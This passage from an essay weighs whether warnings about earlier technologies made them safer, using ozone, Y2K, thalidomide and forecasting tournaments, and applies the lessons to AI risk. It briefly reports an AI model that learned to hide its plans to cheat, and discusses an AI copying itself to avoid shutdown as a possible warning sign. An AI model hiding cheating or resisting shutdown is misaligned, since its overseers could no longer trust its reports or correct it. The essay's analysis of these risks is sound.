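Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism does not require AI to stay passive. They expect its capabilities to keep growing, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world. They think people can keep even a very capable system from gaining dangerous power. For example, a company can refuse to give an agent its bank passwords. They also expect controlling AI to become a larger part of many jobs. But an agent becomes more useful as its owner gives it more access and checks its work less often, so owners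 have a reason to give up this control.

### Which conditions AI meets

AI could be safe even if only some of these causes apply to it. If three causes worked independently and each prevented 90% of disasters, only one disaster in 1,000 would get past all three. But they aren't independent when the harm is very large, because correction, liability and insurance all require people and institutions that survive the accident. A catastrophe would make all of them fail at once, so the table separates ordinary harms from catastrophe.

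| Cause of past safety | Condition it needs | Does AI meet it for ordinary harms? | Does AI meet it for catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction after accidents | People can see and survive early failures, and fix them before worse ones | Yes | Unknown |
| Makers' and users' interest in safety | Those who decide how safe a product is also suffer if it fails | Partly | Partly |
| Liability and insurance | Victims can prove who harmed them, the maker can pay, and insurers can estimate the risk | Partly | No |
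| Slow adoption | Harmful uses spread no faster than defences | Partly | Unknown |
| Competition among many actors | No actor dominates, and some of the strongest protect bystanders | Partly | Unknown |
| Tools act only when people use them | A human decision stands between the system and the harm | Partly | Unknown |

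## Whether the warnings produced the safety

Each cause in that table could work even if nobody had predicted a disaster. But some technologies may have become safer because people feared them and acted. When a technology turns out well after a public outcry, the outcry may still have been needed, just as a patient who recovers after an operation may have needed the operation.

### The preparedness paradox

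Successful prevention looks like a false alarm, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. Suppose an engineer warns a town that its dam is weak, and the town reinforces it. The dam then holds through a great storm. Some residents thank the engineer, while others complain that the work wasted money.

The dam's survival does little to settle their argument. Suppose a weak dam has a 90% chance of failing in such a storm, but only a 2% chance after the repairs, and a sound dam always holds. A sound dam is then only 1.02 times as likely to survive as a repaired weak one (1 ÷ 0.98). Without repairs, a sound dam would have been ten times as likely to survive as a weak one (1 ÷ 0.1), so survival would have been strong evidence against the engineer.

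People who issue warnings can make the opposite mistake and assume that they prevented a disaster because none occurred. Pinker compares the programmers who took credit for preventing a Y2K disaster to a salesman of elephant repellent who points out that there are no elephants around. The absence of elephants doesn't show that the repellent works, just as the dam's survival doesn't show that the residents wasted their money.

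To decide who is right, we need to know the counterfactual, or what would have happened if one thing had been different. Nobody can observe it, but the residents could estimate it by looking at similar dams that nobody reinforced, or by calculating the load on the old concrete. They also have to consider the repairs and the warning separately. If the town had already planned to rebuild the dam that year, the repairs may have saved it, but the engineer's warning would have made no difference.

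### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. The theory still led many people and some governments to give up CFCs in spray cans by 1980, according to *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (Guan, Santer and colleagues, 2026). In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which later stopped most production of CFCs and similar chemicals.

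*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated an atmosphere in which governments never restricted ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The summer radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes by 2060. People in a city such as Washington would have burned in about five minutes.

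The simulation is unusually good counterfactual evidence because laboratory experiments and atmospheric measurements independently support its chemistry. Its weakest assumption is that production would keep growing at 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years, and that nobody would intervene for decades even as people's skin burned faster. Governments would probably have acted at some point even without the 1974 warning. The simulation therefore measures the harm that the restrictions prevented, which is more than the warning itself prevented.

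The warning still saved time, which was valuable because the main CFCs stay in the air for about 50 to 100 years. Without Molina and Rowland's theory, the scientists who found the hole in 1985 would have had much more trouble working out its cause. Manufacturers had little reason to replace CFCs voluntarily. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes after 1974, stopped in the early 1980s when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986 when it seemed likely again. Simon's price mechanism, which makes copper more expensive as it runs short, could not have replaced the warning, because the thinning of the ozone layer would not have raised the price of CFCs.

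Molina and Rowland were right about the cause but did not foresee the worst of the damage. They predicted losses in the upper stratosphere, but the Antarctic hole formed lower down through different reactions, and it shocked the scientists who studied it. The harm had also begun well over a decade before anybody warned about it. Guan and colleagues calculate that modern satellites, had they existed, could have detected human damage to the ozone layer by the late 1950s. Most of that early damage came from carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent.

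Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 scientific assessment projected ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Those dates may change with the full 2026 assessment, which is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

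The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about the recovery, because the weather over Antarctica varies so much. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The Ozone Secretariat reported in November that a strong ring of cold winds had helped make the 2026 hole the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The fall in chlorine is a better guide. Newman told NASA that the 2025 hole would have been more than a million square miles larger if the stratosphere had contained as much chlorine as it did 25 years earlier.

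The repair is also incomplete. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories turn into other products, because its negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the leakage at 3.6% and found that production has been rising. They estimate that this could delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by about seven years if nothing changes.

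### The Y2K bug

Y2K, Pinker's favourite example of a false alarm, is harder to judge than either side usually admits. Many old programs stored years as two digits, so in 2000 they might behave as if it were 1900. People warned that banks, power stations and aircraft could fail. Governments and companies spent between $200 billion and $500 billion on repairs, according to *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, a *Slate* article. Pinker puts the worldwide total at $100 billion, but *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a news report from the time, gives roughly that figure for the United States alone.

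The Y2K bug caused real failures. A New York man was charged a $91,000 late fee for a video rental. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the mistake for months. The US Senate's Y2K committee called its final report *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted* (2000). The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said that many people abroad had hidden their failures out of embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

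It is unclear whether the Y2K repairs averted a crisis. Pinker points out that many countries and small businesses did nothing to prepare and had no problems either. These cases are the right kind of evidence because they show what happened without repairs. Italy and Paraguay, for example, spent little and seemed to fare about as well as the United States. A few unprepared places did have trouble, and the New Zealand column *Rankin On Thursday* mentions major failures in The Gambia. But one such case proves only that the bug could do damage, which few informed sceptics denied.

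Defenders of the repairs reply that the comparison is unfair. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that developing countries relied less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. Some unprepared countries also did a lot of work in the last few months, with help from countries that had started early. And a software company that fixed its product for American customers could send the same fix to everyone else, so even people who did nothing might have benefited from the warnings.

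Those replies work better for Paraguay than for Italy, a rich country with plenty of computers. They also don't explain what happened in 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July, long before they had finished their repairs. According to Crooked Timber's *An echo of Y2K* (2009), none of them had serious problems. This is good evidence about accounting software, which has to handle the new financial year, but weaker evidence about machines that only read the current date.

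A careful study comparing similar organisations with different levels of preparation would be better evidence. The Australian economist Quiggin says in *Y2K* that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how dangerous the Y2K bug was or on the costs and benefits of different responses. He had correctly predicted that there would be few critical failures anywhere. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) concludes that most of the money spent on it was, in retrospect, unproductive or at least misdirected.

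Many schools and small businesses took the main alternative to repairing everything in advance, which was to fix each program when it failed. Suppose a firm spent $1 million checking 1,000 programs and found ten that would have failed. If each failure would have cost $20,000, waiting would have saved the firm $800,000. But if one of the ten controlled a chemical plant, waiting would have been reckless. On the available evidence, the warning was worth heeding for a small number of critical systems, and people spent far too much on the rest.

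### Famine

The biologist Paul Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He expected hundreds of millions to starve in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines killed a few million people that decade, and most of the world became better fed. The main reason was the Green Revolution, in which farmers in Asia and Latin America adopted new varieties of wheat and rice that yielded far more grain when given enough water and fertiliser.

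Ehrlich's warning did not cause the Green Revolution. The American plant breeder Norman Borlaug had started work on wheat in Mexico in 1944, and India bought 18,000 tonnes of seed from his programme in 1966. In the same year, breeders in the Philippines released the rice variety that spread across Asia. Ehrlich's book came out two years later, and readers who believed its claim that emergency programmes would fail had little reason to pay for one.

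Earlier fears had more influence. The Rockefeller Foundation began the Mexican programme largely to help Mexican farmers, but by 1951 its advisers worried that hunger in crowded countries would bring political turmoil and communism. In 1959 a Ford Foundation team warned that India could be 28 million tons short of grain by 1966. The historian John Perkins argues in *Geopolitics and the Green Revolution* (1997) that such fears helped persuade governments and foundations to support plant breeding. Borlaug shared them, and said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that the new crops had won only a "breathing space" while the population kept growing. Fear of famine therefore seems to explain the spread of the research to Asia better than its beginnings in Mexico.

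The economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in 2003 that without the crop varieties developed after 1965, people in developing countries would have eaten 13% to 14% fewer calories in 2000. We can't tell from this how much of the research would have gone ahead if nobody had been afraid. Higher grain prices would have encouraged some of it, as Simon would expect. But farmers can save wheat and rice seed and replant it, so a private breeder earns little from even a very good variety. That left much of the work to governments and charities, which needed a reason other than profit to fund it.

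### Fallout and the nuclear taboo

The campaign against nuclear tests grew after a visible accident. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew died that September. Scientists then found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth. The chemist Linus Pauling organised a petition against testing, which thousands of scientists signed. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test only underground.

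France and China refused to sign the treaty. France continued testing in the open air until 1974, and China until 1980. This suggests that states did not simply lose interest in atmospheric tests once they could test underground, but the two countries had newer weapons programmes, which weakens the comparison. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to fallout, including a wish to reduce tension after the Cuban missile crisis.

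The treaty solved the problem of fallout, which had frightened people, but did little about the weapons. The United States carried out about twice as many tests after signing it as before. The average person's dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at roughly a twentieth of natural background radiation, so continued atmospheric testing would probably have caused a small extra risk of cancer for billions of people rather than a catastrophe.

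The political scientist Nina Tannenwald gives the protesters much more credit. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), she examines why American leaders did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, in Vietnam or in the Gulf War of 1991. She argues that deterrence doesn't fully explain this, because none of the enemies in those wars had nuclear weapons. She thinks a growing belief that using such weapons was unacceptable also restrained leaders, and that the anti-nuclear movement helped create that belief. If she is right, alarm about nuclear weapons is one reason they have not been used in war for 81 years.

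Her best evidence comes from officials who disliked the taboo. In 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told colleagues that the government would have to break it down. He had no motive to invent an obstacle to a policy he wanted, so his complaint is good evidence that the taboo existed, though weaker evidence that it was what kept nuclear weapons from being used. The United States had other reasons for restraint. China and North Vietnam had a nuclear-armed ally in the Soviet Union, and American generals often doubted that nuclear weapons would be much use against scattered troops.

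The taboo may also be weaker among the public than Tannenwald's account suggests. In a survey that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, Americans read about an imaginary war with Iran, and about 60% approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. People may think less carefully when answering a survey than a president would when ordering a strike, but the result makes it hard to treat public revulsion as a permanent safeguard.

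### Thalidomide

A German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and many women took it for nausea in pregnancy. It damaged the limbs and organs of more than 10,000 children around the world. In West Germany, where pharmacies sold it without a prescription for several years, it harmed between 4,000 and 5,000. The United States had 17 known cases.

Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was largely responsible for that difference. When an American company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, she thought its evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more, even as the company complained to her superiors. The 17 American cases came from women who had taken trial samples or bought the drug abroad. The United States had about four times as many births each year as West Germany, so at the West German rate the drug would have harmed at least 16,000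 American children. This estimate is rough, because American doctors might have prescribed the drug less freely, but few counterfactual estimates are based on such a direct comparison.

Kelsey had not heard any warning about birth defects when she first refused to approve thalidomide. She worried about missing data and, later, about reports of nerve damage. She could refuse because a 1938 law required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Congress had passed it because a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people the year before, and it now protected Americans from a danger that nobody had predicted.

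Public anger about thalidomide then helped to pass another law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to regulate drug companies, and his bill was in trouble when newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress approved a version of it that October. The law required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so other provisions were more useful for preventing a similar disaster. They gave the FDA more control over trials and ended a rule that let a drug go on sale automatically if the agency didn't object in time.

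The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law more than halved the number of new drugs and cost patients more than it saved them. Other economists replied that the number was already falling before 1962 and also fell in countries without such a law. The preparedness paradox can apply to a law's harms too, because patients who die because nobody developed the drug they needed are as hard to identify as the children Kelsey protected.

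### When the alarm did the damage

Pinker's examples of harmful alarm, the missile gap and the invasion of Iraq, also need counterfactuals. In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25. The United States still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. If the false alarm had been the main cause of the build-up, the correction would probably have slowed it more. Rivalry between the armed services and Kennedy's promises to voters probably mattered too, so Pinker's statement that the alarm "set off" the arms race is too strong.

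Iraq is a clearer case. Inspectors found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction after the 2003 invasion, and more than 100,000 civilians died violently in the years that followed. President George W. Bush had said that "we cannot wait for the final proof", which resembles Taleb's rule that one needs evidence of safety. But an invasion is itself dangerous and can't be undone, so the same rule should have counted against it. UN inspectors were also already in Iraq before the invasion and could have kept looking for weapons.

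Fear of population growth did harm of a different kind. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to sterilise all men with three or more children. During the state of emergency that began in 1975, Indian officials sterilised about eight million people in one year, many of them under threat of losing pay or housing. Foreign governments and lenders had been urging India to control its population for years. The policy followed from the belief, spread by Ehrlich and many others, that population growth would soon cause mass starvation.

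The best figures on the harm that caution can cause come from nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down almost half of its nuclear capacity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate how the grid would have run without the shutdowns. They found that coal replaced much of the lost electricity, and in a 2019 working paper they estimated that the resulting air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year. The version they published in 2022 gave a lower estimate of the total cost to society. In Japan, another group of economists estimated that higher electricity prices after the shutdowns led to at least 1,280 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident.

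Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels, with a range from 420,000 to about 7 million. Anti-nuclear campaigners deserve some of the blame that people citing such figures place on them for the deaths more reactors would have prevented. But rising costs and slower growth in demand had already led American companies to cancel dozens of reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It is much easier to show that fear caused the plant closures after 2011.

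### Which warnings helped

| | What people did | Best evidence about the alternative | Likely effect of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Stopped making most CFCs | A physical model of the atmosphere | Large benefit |
| Thalidomide | Demanded better evidence from drug companies | Countries that allowed the drug | Large benefit from the 1938 law, disputed for the 1962 law |
| Famine | Bred and spread new crops | Estimates of harvests without them | Some benefit from early fears, none from Ehrlich's book |
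| Nuclear tests | Moved them underground | France and China, which kept testing in the open air | Probably a modest benefit |
| Nuclear use | Refrained from it | Officials' private complaints about a taboo | Disputed |
| Y2K | Checked and repaired software | Places that did little | Small benefit at great cost |
| Iraq | Invaded | The failure to find the weapons | Great harm |
| Nuclear power after 2011 | Closed reactors | Data on what replaced them | Harm |

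The most useful warnings were about something people could change without creating a comparable danger. Molina and Rowland named a group of chemicals and made predictions that other scientists could test. Ehrlich, by contrast, predicted a disaster that he thought nobody could avert. The warnings about Iraq and reactors were specific enough to act on, but the people who acted on them gave too little weight to the dangers of war and coal.

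The amount of alarm was also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. As Quiggin points out, governments and companies spent enormous sums on Y2K with almost no serious research behind them, while decades of research on climate change have not led to vigorous action. The difference may be that the Y2K bug had a deadline and would have hurt the organisations that failed to prepare, whereas much of the harm from a coal plant falls on people who live elsewhere or later.

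Useful warnings are hard to tell from useless ones in advance. In 1975 the chairman of DuPont reportedly dismissed the ozone theory as science fiction. Pinker uses similar language about AI, warning that people will worry as much about a "science-fiction plot line" as about a genuine hazard. He may be right about AI, but an unfamiliar danger can sound fanciful whether or not it is real.

### Effort as part of the record

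Pinker accepts much of this. In the *Globe and Mail* essay, he calls for people to rank the threats, then find and carry out ways to reduce them. He says that cutting carbon emissions and nuclear arsenals to zero will take "enormous amounts of persuasion, pressure, and will". His evidence that such problems can be solved includes the ozone layer and atmospheric testing, and in both cases the persuasion began with warnings that something was badly wrong. If problems get solved partly because people give such warnings, those people are among the causes of the good record, along with the engineers and the markets.

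If alarm helped to make earlier technologies safe, the same process may already be under way with AI. Many people are worried about it, including some who build it, and governments have begun to regulate it. This mechanism-based induction is a good argument for optimism, and more persuasive than a list of failed prophecies. Like Romer's conditional optimism, though, it holds only if people keep working to make AI safe.

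Some warnings about AI are easier to act on than others. The OpenAI researchers whose model learned to hide its plans to cheat could tell other developers what to avoid. A forecaster who warns of a 20% chance of extinction may persuade people that the problem deserves attention, but developers still have to find out what to change.

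## How past warnings and forecasts turned out

Warnings about technology can be useful even if most of them are false, as long as people warn about harmful technologies more often than about harmless ones. Optimists argue that forecasts of an AI disaster are probably wrong because people also predicted disaster from earlier technologies and were usually wrong. But collections of old false alarms don't show whether people warned more often about the technologies that turned out to be harmful.

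### Andreessen on moral panics

In his well-known June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that "every new technology that matters", from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. By this he meant a contagious belief that the technology will destroy the world or society. As evidence, he cited the Pessimists Archive, an online collection of old newspaper clippings about the dangers of bicycles, radio and other inventions.

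Andreessen immediately conceded that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic therefore doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about. He objects that panic inflates concerns that may be legitimate and makes serious problems harder to deal with. Panic can do this as easily when the danger is real as when it is imaginary.

Andreessen's main reason for thinking AI won't kill us comes from what AI is, rather than from past panics. He calls the fear a category error, because AI is mathematics and computer code, not a living thing that evolved to fight for survival, and he says it will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a system can pursue a goal without being alive, as chess programs do. Andreessen also questions the motives of people who are paid to study AI risk, but he makes money by investing in AI, so an argument from motives would count against him as well.

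He does rely on the record when he discusses jobs. People have feared for centuries that machines would cause mass unemployment, he writes, "and yet, it never happens". His explanation is that machines lower prices, people spend the savings on other things, and that spending creates new jobs. This explanation concerns the total number of jobs. Britain had roughly 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1820 and about 40,000 in 1850, so a weaver who predicted that power looms would destroy his trade was right. The fear of machines looks like a false alarm only if we judge it by the prediction of mass unemployment and ignore predictions like the weaver's.

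### Coffee, tobacco and leaded petrol

Some optimists rely on a single example. According to the blogger algon33, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. One fear that came to nothing shows only that some fears are mistaken, which everyone already knew. In 2024, Scott Alexander parodied the argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, by saying that he once heard of somebody who wrongly thought halibut weren't fish, so AI must be a fish too.

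A single case picked at random would be slight evidence. But people who cite the fear of coffee have usually looked for a fear that now seems silly, and among thousands of old warnings they could find one whether 5% or 95% were false. Even a whole archive of silly fears would look much the same in either case.

Alexander also considered a more charitable reading, in which coffee is a reminder of many other panics, such as those about marijuana and violent video games. He answered that people have also feared many dangers too little, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid painkiller OxyContin. An optimist would therefore have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, which Alexander thinks nobody has done and perhaps nobody could do.

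A fair count would have to start with a list of technologies chosen by someone who didn't know what people had said about them. Researchers could then search for early warnings about each technology and judge how it turned out. An archive that starts from the warnings leaves out every harm that nobody predicted. Researchers would also have to decide how to score cases like ozone depletion, where people acted on the warning and prevented most of the damage.

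People ignored early, correct warnings about tobacco and leaded petrol. King James I called smoking "dangerous to the Lungs" in 1604, and the physician Alice Hamilton and other scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925, two years after it went on sale. CFCs are a better example of a harm nobody predicted, since manufacturers had been selling them for more than 40 years when Molina and Rowland published their theory that CFCs could destroy ozone. The ignored warnings are a reason to take warnings seriously, and CFCs show that a lack of warnings is weak evidence of safety.

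Alexander found the same weakness in an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of releasing energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows overconfidence, but it is one example, chosen because of how it ended. Experts have also correctly called perpetual motion machines impossible.

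In a 2025 essay, "The Doomers Were Right", algon33 argues that even fears that people mocked often came true. Socrates worried that writing would weaken people's memories, and few people now learn epic poems by heart. Kings worried that coffee houses would breed rebellion. Charles II tried to close England's coffee houses in 1675, and 13 years later a revolution removed his brother from the throne. Alexander makes the same point in a footnote, where he credits coffee-house meetings with a part in that revolution and the French one.

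Whether such a fear counts as a correct warning depends on who is judging. A king and a supporter of Parliament would have disagreed about the coffee houses. Some of the essay's other examples are weaker. It offers no evidence, for instance, for its claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. The essay also acknowledges that the old warnings got many details wrong and that the innovations were worth having on balance. This gives optimists some support, because if the fears came true and life improved anyway, people can evidently cope with much of what they fear.

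### What a record of false alarms implies

Let us grant that most old warnings were false. Bayes' rule, the formula behind Bayesian updating, shows why this doesn't make a new warning worthless. The figures here are only illustrative. Suppose that 10% of new technologies do serious harm, and that people warn about 80% of the harmful ones and 40% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, the numbers would be:

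| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No serious harm | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

Of the 440 technologies that people warned about, 360 were harmless, so 82% of the warnings were false. Ignoring warnings would still discard useful information, because about 18% of the technologies with a warning caused serious harm (80 of 440), compared with 10% of all technologies and less than 4% of those without a warning (20 of 560).

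The warning raises the probability of serious harm because harmful technologies are twice as likely as harmless ones to attract one. If Andreessen is right that every important technology causes a panic, then harmful and harmless important technologies are equally likely to cause one, so a panic is no evidence either way and the chance of serious harm stays at 10%. His generalisation would be a reason to ignore the panic and examine the technology, but not to think the technology safe.

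A warning would be reassuring only if people warned about harmless technologies more often than about harmful ones. Suppose 10% of technologies cause serious harm, and people warn about 40% of those and 60% of the harmless ones. A technology that drew a warning would then have about a 7% chance of causing serious harm. This pattern could arise if people feared whatever was unfamiliar and overlooked dangers in ordinary products such as cigarettes. A collection of false alarms can't prove that the pattern exists, because it contains no harmful technologies to compare.

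Optimists can reasonably object to the 10% starting figure. If 1% of technologies do serious harm, the same kind of warning raises the chance to only 2%. The starting figure for catastrophe is even less certain because no technology has yet caused one, and the table can't be used to estimate it.

Warnings differ in quality. If specialists warned about 60% of harmful technologies but only 5% of harmless ones, their warning would raise the probability that a technology is harmful from 10% to 57%. Some of the most prominent people who warn about AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, helped invent its current methods, but so did Yann LeCun, who thinks the risk of extinction is close to zero. The most relevant historical cases would therefore be those in which specialists disagreed, and newspaper stories about bicycles provide little evidence of how those cases turned out.

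### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Old warnings are hard to score because most were vague. In 1980 Simon proposed a bet to settle his dispute with Ehrlich about whether population growth would make resources scarce. He let Ehrlich pick the raw materials and any period longer than a year. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose ten years and an imaginary purchase of $200 each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the same metals cost more in 1990, after inflation, and the other three would pay him if they cost less.

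The world's population grew by about 800 million during those ten years, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Together they lost more than half their real value, so Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The starting date helped Simon in his bet with Ehrlich, because metal prices were high in 1980 and a recession soon reduced demand. According to Paul Sabin's *The Bet* (2013), economists later simulated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won roughly 60% of them. He would have won easily from 2000 to 2010, when China's growth pushed metal prices up. A single decade was therefore weak evidence about the long-term trend, just as a few peaceful decades are weak evidence about war.

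The simulations don't vindicate Ehrlich, though, because he had predicted mass starvation, a much bigger problem than more expensive tungsten. Simon preferred to compare prices with wages, but the bet adjusted them for general inflation instead. Wages rose faster than prices over the century, so Simon would probably have won more often by his own measure.

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another bet, on 15 trends such as higher temperatures and less cropland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. He compared their offer to betting on the condition of a running track when he had predicted that runners would get faster. Since then the planet has warmed and life expectancy has risen, so each side could have won the bet it preferred.

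### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to collect precise forecasts on many questions. According to Bridget Williams, who helped report the results, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part between June and October. They made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

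The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined. The AI figures come from the institute's separate account of the AI questions, and the experts in those rows are AI specialists.

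| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction is about eight times the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. Even the lower estimate is rather alarming, since it means about one chance in 260, or about 30 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion.

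The experts were not a typical sample. The organisers recruited some of them through groups that work on existential risk, and 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. About half of the experts also dropped out. Estimates of such risks can also depend heavily on the answer format. In a parallel survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about one in 15 million when they answered in odds. Tournament participants had more practice with probabilities, so the format probably affected them less, but nobody tested this.

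Base rates did not settle the arguments, because the participants disagreed about what to count. Williams reports that teams estimating the chance of a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years found base rates between 0.1% and 0.5% a year, depending on the period and the epidemics they included. The most common figures, 0.3% to 0.35%, implied a chance of 20% to 24% by 2100. Most forecasters gave lower estimates because they thought that vaccines and better public health had made natural epidemics less deadly. For biological weapons, they disagreed about whether to include failed or suspected attacks. Most counted only confirmed cases, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions.

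Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is a reason to suspect those people of bias, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are too high, and superforecasters can also look for confirmation.

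### Why the two camps disagree

The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

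Both the sceptics and the worried group thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would lead to a very bad outcome, such as extinction or a collapse in human well-being, not far below the worried group's 40%.

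Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group began from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both reference classes have real history behind them. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in actual systems.

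In his essay, Andreessen asked what testable prediction people who fear AI make and how anyone would know that danger was near. The participants tried to answer such questions by looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would report that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a report would make the sceptics more worried, while the worried group would be somewhat reassured if none appeared. But learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Most of their disagreement concerns events after 2030.

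Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk. They expected alarm to make AI safer, as it did with ozone.

Some of the disagreement may come from what people have read. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts knew the fewest safety concepts. Learning about these concepts may make people worry, but people who already worry have more reason to read about them. Only about 10% of the experts Field contacted replied.

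### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They had given these probabilities to what AI then achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
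| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios would overstate the evidence, because faster progress in AI explains all four results, making them closer to one surprise than four. The results are moderately good evidence that the experts understood AI's progress better than the superforecasters did.

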